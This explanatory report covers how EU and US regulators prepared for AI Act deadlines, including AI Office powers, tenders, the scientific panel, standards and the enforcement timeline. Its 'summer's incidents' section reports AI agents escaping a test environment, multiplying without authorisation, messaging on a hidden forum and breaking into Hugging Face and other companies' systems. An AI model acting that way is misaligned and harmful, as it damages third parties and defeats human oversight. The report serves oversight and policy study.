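# Preparing AI safety evidence ahead of known regulatory dates

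## Why evidence is prepared before a decision is due

Pre-positioning means producing or organising evidence before a decision is due, so that decision-makers have it in time. In AI safety, that evidence consists mostly of tests of what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, along with incident records and expert reviews. Regulators, legislators and ministers use this evidence, and much of their work follows dates set well in advance. These dates mark milestones, which are scheduled events at which a rule takes effect, a body makes a decision or a government makes a commitment. For example, a law may specify years ahead when each of its parts becomes binding.

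Researchers rarely finish a study exactly when officials need it. A trial of whether a chatbot helps beginners with dangerous biology needs funding, ethical approval, participants and access to the model, and the results then have to be analysed and reviewed. This takes months and can take more than a year. If the results arrive in October for a decision made in August, officials will have already written their guidance and companies will have spent money following it. Neither will want to start again because of one paper.

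Officials also publish their own documents late. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply in February 2025 with a set of banned practices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its guidelines on those bans two days after they took effect. The Act also required a code of practice by 2 May 2025 for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. The Commission published the code on 10 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Companies then had 23 days before the obligations for these models applied.

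### Three ways to prepare

Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search for developments that will raise policy questions later. The AI Act requires a modest version of this, since the Commission must review each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk systems need changing. In its first review, of 22 May 2026, the Commission left the high-risk list unchanged and judged it too early to say how the bans were working. It also noted a possible gap around systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. A law adopted that summer added a ban on both. Legislators had probably noticed the gap independently of the review, because the Future of Privacy Forum dates the political agreement on that law to the same month as the review.

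An evidence inventory is a maintained record of what is known on a set of questions, how well it is supported and what is missing. It could be a table with one row for each question that a regulator is likely to ask, such as whether current models can find and exploit software flaws unaided. The columns would list the relevant studies, a grade for their strength, the models they covered and the evidence still lacking. Funders can use the last column to see what to commission while there is still time before a deadline. A collection of examples is less useful for this purpose. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has run a repository of companies' AI-literacy practices since February 2025. The repository gives other companies an idea of what the Commission expects, but it is not a graded record of which practices work.

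Standing rapid-response capacity means keeping people, tests, access and contracts ready so that an institution can answer a new question in days or weeks. New York recently tried to build this capacity. In autumn 2026, shortly before its law on the most capable AI models was due to take effect, the state launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that it has 80 researchers. The governor had first announced the project in January 2026, with 55 million dollars in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so getting from announcement to launch took most of a year. The centre has scientists and gets computing power from Empire AI, a public-private partnership in the state, but it lacks access to unreleased models. Engadget's *New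 York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so its staff could not test a model due for release next month.

Evidence prepared early can become outdated before the decision is made, because of newer models or events. A score for one model may lose most of its value when the developer releases the next. The procedure used to produce the score stays useful for longer, provided someone maintains it and can run it again.

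### Policy windows

The standard account of when ready-made proposals succeed comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, he tried to explain why a subject that specialists have discussed for years suddenly reaches the top of a government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams.

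The first stream is problems, which are conditions that officials have come to believe they must act on, perhaps because a statistic has worsened or a disaster has drawn attention to them. The second is proposals, which specialists inside and outside government draft, criticise and recombine, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and consistent with the specialists' own values. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a limited period in which the three streams can meet. Somebody usually has to bring them together, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They have had a proposal for a long time and attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent. On this account, the window is a poor time to begin drafting or research.

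The Substack writer gabsherm applies the idea to AI in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* and gives three American examples. Within days of the 2008 financial collapse, Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a bank rescue whose terms, by this account, grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal that predated the crisis by months. After the 2020 SolarWinds hack, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, drawing on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had long lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act.

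The examples support the general point less firmly than they first seem to. All three are successes, so they don't show how many prepared plans were never used. The incident-reporting law passed only in 2022, so that window stayed open for more than a year. In each case, as gabsherm concedes, the winning text came through relationships inside government, so the examples are a weak precedent for outside researchers. The material prepared in advance was also a proposal rather than evidence that the proposal would work.

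Although the essay describes policy windows as brief and unpredictable, Kingdon allowed that some open on schedule, such as when a programme comes up for renewal. Others open because of events that nobody could schedule. Before a scheduled window, researchers know the day, the body that will decide and often the wording of the question, so they can plan back from the date and choose a study that fits. Before a crisis they know none of this, but they can keep staff, tests and short proposals ready and guess what kind of trouble will come.

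Legislators can also use a planned amendment to address a problem that arises unexpectedly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to reduce administrative burdens and postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators wanted it in force before 2 August 2026, when much of the Act was due to start applying, and it entered into force six days before that date. The amendment also bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators explain that such "nudification" applications had spread since they adopted the original Act. They had to decide what developers must do to stay outside the ban, and settled on "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and abuse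 detection. Anyone with good evidence on how well those safeguards work had at most about six months to influence the text, from the proposal to the political agreement between Parliament and Council in May 2026.

### The dates that matter here

Most of the milestones in the table below are applicability dates, the days from which people must obey a provision of a law already in force or from which authorities can enforce it. These two dates can differ for the same provision. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and providers of general-purpose AI models have had to meet their obligations under it since 2 August 2025, but enforcement of those obligations began only on 2 August 2026. From then on, the AI Office could threaten to fine a provider that did not comply with an information request, which is a formal demand for documents or answers.

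The European entries follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which accounts for the Digital Omnibus. California's dates are based on the state constitution. Each two-year legislative session opens on the first Monday of December in an even-numbered year, and most bills must pass by the end of August in the session's second year.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
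| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: definitions, AI-literacy duty and first bans apply |
| February 2025 | AI summit in Paris |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: obligations for general-purpose AI models apply; EU-level bodies due, including the scientific panel of independent experts who advise and alert the AI Office |
| February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most remaining rules apply, among them transparency rules; enforcement starts, including for general-purpose AI models |
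| 31 August 2026 | California: last day for most bills of the 2025–26 session to pass; the governor has until 30 September to sign or veto them |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies |
| 7 December 2026 | California: 2027–28 session opens |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) running |
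| 2027 | AI summit in Geneva |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: rules apply to high-risk systems in listed uses such as employment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The 2 December 2026 date also applies to one of the transparency rules, Article 50(2), which covers systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video. Providers have until then to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, but newer systems get no grace period.

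The table includes the summits, although they impose no legal duties, because governments use them to announce commitments. A host country's plans give researchers a date to work towards long before anyone has agreed a text.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers of the most capable models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That left nine months before the law took effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, the largest developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or sooner in some cases. A similar law in Illinois, which adds independent audits, starts at the same time. California's law has applied since January 2026 and allows 15 days for an incident report, according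 to The Paypers.

Researchers usually need to have their evidence ready well before the date in such a table. By the time a rule applies, legislators have chosen its wording and officials have often drafted the guidance that explains what it means in practice. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The first of the rules concerned apply in December 2027, so the formal opportunity to submit evidence on classification closed more than sixteen months earlier. American federal agencies also accept comments on a proposed rule or question until a closing date, and collect them in a public file called a comment docket.

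Some regulatory dates recur, so a finding that misses one may still be useful for the next. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, under current guidance, send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state every quarter.

### What arriving on time is worth

Decision analysts value a study by estimating how much it would improve a decision on average. They call this average improvement the expected value of information. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

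Suppose that a study has a 30% chance of changing a choice, that the change is worth 100 units of whatever the decision-maker cares about, and that the study costs 10. In the other 70% of cases it confirms what officials would have done anyway and, for this purpose, adds nothing. If the study is sure to arrive in time, its net expected value is

0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

Now give it a 50% chance of arriving late, and assume that a late study is worth nothing. The cost stays the same, because the team has to pay its researchers either way:

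0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 5.

The research is as good as before, but its net value has fallen by three quarters. If the chance of arriving in time falls below one in three, the study costs more than it returns. A funder could spend up to 15 extra units, the difference between the two results, on starting earlier or arranging model access in advance and still do no worse than with the unreliable schedule.

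The assumption about late studies is harsh, because legislators sometimes move a date and a finding that misses one annual review can be used in the next. If a late study kept 40% of its value, the second result would rise from 5 to 11. One could also object that such calculations favour questions tied to a date over more important questions that have none.

Finishing early carries its own risk, because the finding may be out of date when it is needed. Suppose an early start guarantees delivery but leaves a one-in-four chance that newer models will have made the finding obsolete by then. The net value is then 0.75 × 30 − 10, or 12.5. That is higher than for the study with an even chance of being late, but well below the 20 for one that is both current and on time. A team could recover some of the difference by building and checking its test early and running it on the newest models in the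 last weeks before the decision, as long as the extra run costs less than 7.5 units and the developers grant access when asked.

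## The European AI Office before and after 2 August 2026

Testing a model shortly before a decision requires access from its developer, which the AI Office could not demand until 2 August 2026. In the year before that date, the AI Act already imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. All providers had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models.

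The AI Office spent that first year talking with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks technical compliance dialogues. Providers also had to notify the Office of models with systemic risk and report serious incidents to it, and the Commission expected those that had signed the code of practice to submit a safety framework and model reports. By August 2026 the Office therefore had a good deal of evidence, but much of it came from the companies it was about to supervise.

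The Office found it harder to test the models itself. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. By then, officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments, but had not been given access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public authority to have tested Mythos directly. Anthropic did offer the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that access would become mandatory in August where the Office needed it.

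### What the Commission could do from that day

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Act's drafters arranged in order of severity. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, when the answers are insufficient or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Article 93 allows it to order a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of taking further action.

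Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Act gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not change any of these powers.

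The Commission adopted the detailed procedure for evaluations on 20 July 2026, but it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. The delay probably mattered little, since the Office was starting with written questions. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), for access to the infrastructure that runs it, and for every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also tell a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without that clause, a provider could read the questions in a confidential test from its logs the first time the Commission used it.

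### The help the Commission ordered in advance

Officials had begun preparing for these evaluations fifteen months earlier. On 28 April 2025 the Commission announced a tender, numbered EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, for technical assistance worth about €9 million. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five of them cover one kind of risk each:

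- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive use of models in cyberattacks
- loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

Lot 6 pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The other five lots share much the same set of services, in varying amounts.

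The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios, thresholds and a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about and where an AI model would help. Regulators need these to interpret test scores. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, officials need to know which step towards a weapon those questions represent and what score should worry them.

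Next come new evaluations that only the Commission may see. Developers can train a model on published test questions, sometimes unintentionally, and its score then overstates its abilities. A secret test stays informative longer, but it is expensive to write and the Commission has to guard it.

Contractors also fit existing public evaluations into the risk models. This is the quickest way to get evaluations ready to run, because other researchers have already written and checked the questions. The contractors also write a reference procedure and a reporting template, so that assessments of different models follow the same steps and officials can compare them. The template will probably stay useful longer than anything else in the tender.

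The Office can order complex evaluations on demand for needs that nobody can specify in advance. The notice's examples are red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. This part of the tender comes closest to a standing capacity for rapid response, although only red-teaming is likely to produce results within weeks. An uplift study takes months even with the contract in place.

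Finally, the contractors regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents, sources of risk, safeguards and elicitation techniques (the methods testers use to draw out a model's full abilities). This contracted horizon scanning adds to the Office's own monitoring.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces the winners of Lot 1. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium, which includes SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons expertise and Equistamp for building the evaluations. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4, which covers harmful manipulation, but the announcement does not name that lot's lead contractor.

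SecureBio (2026) says that, for the biological part, it will adapt tests it already has, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also measure how human experts do on the same questions, so that the Commission can compare a model's score with theirs. SecureBio had earlier won a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so some of its preparation predated the European contract.

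The budget is modest for such a list. If the Commission had split €9 million evenly among six lots of three years each, every lot would get

9,000,000 ÷ (6 × 3) = €500,000 a year.

That would pay for a small specialist team. It would not pay for many large studies with human participants.

### What could be ready by August

The Commission took almost as long to select its experts and contractors as they would have needed to produce substantial work. The table shows the number of days between the main dates.

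| Step | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender announced to FAR.AI's selection made public | 28 April 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 281 |
| FAR.AI's selection made public to start of enforcement powers | 3 February 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 180 |
| Call for panel experts to their appointment | 16 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 350 |
| Panel's appointment to start of enforcement powers | 1 June 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 62 |

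FAR.AI's consortium has three years, or 1,096 days. If it began work on the day of the announcement, it had used 180 of those days, or about 16%, when the powers started.

In half a year, a team could have held the first workshops, drafted risk models and a template, begun the briefings and adapted public tests such as SecureBio's. New secret tests with expert comparisons would have been much harder to finish, and a large uplift study harder still. This is a judgement based on the calendar and the nature of the tasks, and a team that started with half-finished tests could have done better.

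The Commission could have announced the tender earlier. To give the contractors a full year before August 2026, assuming selection took the same 281 days, it would have had to announce the tender 646 days ahead, around 25 October 2024. That was twelve weeks after the Act entered into force, so officials would have had to write the tender while the AI Office was still recruiting its first staff. The entire three-year programme could not have been finished in time, because the Commission would have had to announce it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sensible aim for August 2026 was a first set of tests that the contractors could improve later.

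The panel's delay is harder to excuse. It was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) shows that the Commission adopted the rules for setting it up on 7 March 2025 but opened the call for experts only in June and accepted applications until 14 September, six weeks after the panel was due. The Commission announced the 60 members 260 days later, in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members had two months before enforcement began, and held their first meeting in that time.

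The AI Office also still had staff to recruit. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on safety. The small difference may only reflect how officials counted, but the figures show no sign of a rush to hire safety staff before the deadline. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Outside groups had written a letter calling for active use of the new powers and a report calling for more staff. Soares quotes one of the letter's organisers, from SaferAI, who wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

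Some practical tools were ready on time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These let the Office learn of problems that providers have not reported. The Commission had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

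### The scientific panel's powers

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Members can start preparing one without waiting for an assignment. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin when the panel supplies it.

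The panel cannot question a provider directly. For a given task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, the member who leads the work, and two contributors. If the rapporteur needs information from a provider, at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise a request to the AI Office. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers only what the task requires. The Office again has two weeks to respond and can refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the information request, and only the rapporteur and contributors may see the answers, for a limited time.

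A panel of 60 part-time experts could take some time to collect 20 or 31 votes, especially in a dispute about a new kind of evidence. The regulation allows a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects, but leaves the details to the panel's rules. The high thresholds protect companies from demands that only a few members support. They also make it more likely that experts will give the Office urgent advice informally, by telling officials what they would ask.

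According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members work at universities, and others come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair, and the members include Yoshua Bengio. Several members have careers in testing advanced models, which is the reason to appoint them but also creates conflicts of interest.

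The regulation defines independence mainly in relation to AI providers. Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. A contract with the AI Office does not disqualify anyone, and some members have ties to the Office or its contractors. Adam Gleave, who sits on the panel, co-founded FAR.AI. Another member, Markus Anderljung, is a longtime researcher at GovAI, one of FAR.AI's subcontractors on Lot 1. Abate is both a member and an adviser to the Office.

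Members must declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them, update the declaration when circumstances change and accept its publication. The panel's secretariat must identify and manage conflicts, and the Commission takes them into account when it assigns tasks. If the Commission hires a member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether this affects the member's current panel work and, if so, reassign that work. On a plain reading of these rules, Gleave should not be the rapporteur on whether FAR.AI's risk thresholds are sound.

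These safeguards have two weak points. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so the body that pays the contractors also helps to decide whether their staff have a conflict. The regulation also does not itself require a member with an interest to sit out a vote. However, barring contractors' staff altogether would leave fewer evaluators to choose from. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models as very thin, and many of them will have worked for a developer or a regulator. Publishing the declarations and keeping members away from their employers' work is a reasonable compromise, provided the secretariat enforces it.

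Experts who carry out evaluations must meet a stricter test of independence. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. The provider whose model is being evaluated can also object to an expert. The Commission may appoint panel members directly, without another call for applicants. This may be one of the procedure's most useful features, since setting up the panel took 350 days.

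### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, before the powers began, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that they met obstacles while pursuing the goals of the test, then multiplied without authorisation and exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a hidden forum. OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented security incident.

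On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public. The previous year's dialogues had evidently given the companies a contact at the Commission. The officials added that they might follow up more formally, which they gained the power to do on 2 August.

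The Office sent its first information requests within the month, but accounts differ on the day. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, while others give 24 August. The requests must have gone out before the 29th, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The 29th was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, so the news probably became official that day. Monday 24 August fits Borak's report, which does not give a sending date. If that date is right, the Office used its new power after 22 days.

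Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, the use of independent outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

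The Office did not need finished evaluations to write either set of questions. It could base them on the Act and the code of practice, and a year of dialogues had shown which companies had not come forward. In May, Christoph had said the Office could either ask routine questions soon after 2 August to establish a baseline or wait for a specific failure. The August requests were routine, even though the failures had already happened.

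### The panel's first task

On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how far people can still follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned in her speech incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models.

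Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient, and that the Office then sent formal requests. In a speech that day, Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. The October reports may therefore describe the August requests, and the incidents may be why those requests drew interest.

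The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves on Friday 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias. It asked how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel helped to write these requests. It does not mention a qualified alert or a rapporteur, so the members seem to have advised officials directly and avoided the voting thresholds.

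The panel's questions therefore reached the companies four weeks after the special meeting and 96 days after the powers began. Four weeks was quick for a body of 60 people who had not yet met in person, and it was possible because experts can write questions from what they already know. The longer delay came earlier, between the July attack and the October meeting. If the Commission had appointed the panel by August 2025, as planned, its members would have had a year to agree on what to ask after an escape.

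In November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. Companies had also filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Information requests cannot reveal what a provider has not noticed, so the Office will also need other sources, such as reports from the organisations that agents attack, whistleblowers, and tests of whether a provider's monitoring would detect an agent's escape.

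The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN risks and loss of control. Apart from evaluations in general, these are the subjects of the first five lots of the tender, which the Commission had announced almost nineteen months earlier. The panel had been useful to consult, but it was still deciding which evidence to produce.

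Lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court may have to decide whether the Office has jurisdiction, which even an excellent technical account of the attack would not settle. The Commission had named loss of control as a systemic risk in the tender of April 2025, and it could have prepared for this question by covering models that escape before release in its guidance.

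Several newspapers called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told ECO in November that information requests always come first and that investigations might follow. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began at a similar pace. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The officials enforcing that law also had a larger staff than the AI Office has, and years of experience with competition cases.

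The next date was 2 December 2026, when the ban on "nudification" and similar systems that the Digital Omnibus had added began to apply. National authorities and the AI Office share its enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of such apps. It sent them under the Digital Services Act because they concerned the app stores and platforms through which people find the apps.

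The questions were ready on the day, but the Commission had published only draft guidelines on how the bans apply. It is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, 37 days after the new ban took effect. Meanwhile, developers have to judge for themselves which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". Researchers who were too late to inform the legislators' decision on that wording can still send the Commission evidence on how well the safeguards work.

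## The high-risk rules whose date moved from 2026 to 2027

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were also due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began that day as planned, but the Digital Omnibus on AI had just postponed the high-risk rules. Some people had been preparing for the original date since 2023.

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The listed uses include hiring, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. AI is also high-risk when it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules applied to those products from August 2027.

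Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also need a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for doing all this consistently.

### Why providers needed standards

The Act states most of these duties in general terms. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure and no test, and an engineer could not learn from the Act alone how to test a system for robustness. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the main articles down into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 deal directly with a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or people trusting a system's output too readily. Another 40 prescribe a process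 and 20 require a document. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management prescribe a process, because the Act leaves providers to find the risks themselves. The raters all worked in AI at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific, so the figure of 27 is approximate.

European law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements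 the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to defend its own interpretation of phrases such as "appropriate level". Existing international standards are of limited help. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 describes how to set up a management system for AI, but according to the European Commission, its goals and definitions don't match those of the Act.

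### What was late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, so the drafters were working from a proposal that legislators were still negotiating. The final text differed, and the Commission had to replace its request.

The first deadline for the standards was April 2025. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements). It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later, and allowed two months of that period for an updated work plan.

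When JTC 21's secretariat briefed member states that September, it gave the new deadline as August 2026. The date in the decision is the binding one, though nobody can have expected the drafters to meet it. The secretariat also projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reproduces the briefing. Even on that forecast, companies would have received the standards at about the time they had to comply, or later.

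The secretariat said the delay occurred because the subject was new, participants from more than 20 countries needed time to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Substack writer adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable from the start.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to speed up work on standards. Under the plan in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could "undermine consensus and lead to serious unintended consequences".

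The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July, three days before the original applicability date of 2 August. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, 73 days after the original date. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so providers still needed other standards for measuring accuracy and defending systems against attack.

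Officials were behind with their own tasks too, as the dates collected by the Future of Privacy Forum show.

| Support for the high-risk rules | Original deadline | Position in late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards in ten areas | April 2025, then 31 August 2025 | One standard published, none yet harmonised |
| National supervisory authorities | 2 August 2025 | Final contact points notified by five countries, provisional ones by three |
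| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft only |

### From a movable date to a fixed one

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. It wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on whether standards and other support were ready. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, says the Commission would first have had to decide formally that adequate support existed, even if standards were already available. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the rules would have applied six months after that decision for the listed uses and a year after it for regulated products. A backstop limited the delay for the listed uses to 16 months.

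This would have made planning difficult, and CADE called the date "a moving target" for businesses. A company or research team could have had as little as six months' notice, which is too short for many studies of how people use a system.

Parliament and Council replaced the mechanism with fixed dates. The adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months after the original date, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators added in a recital that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time". If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

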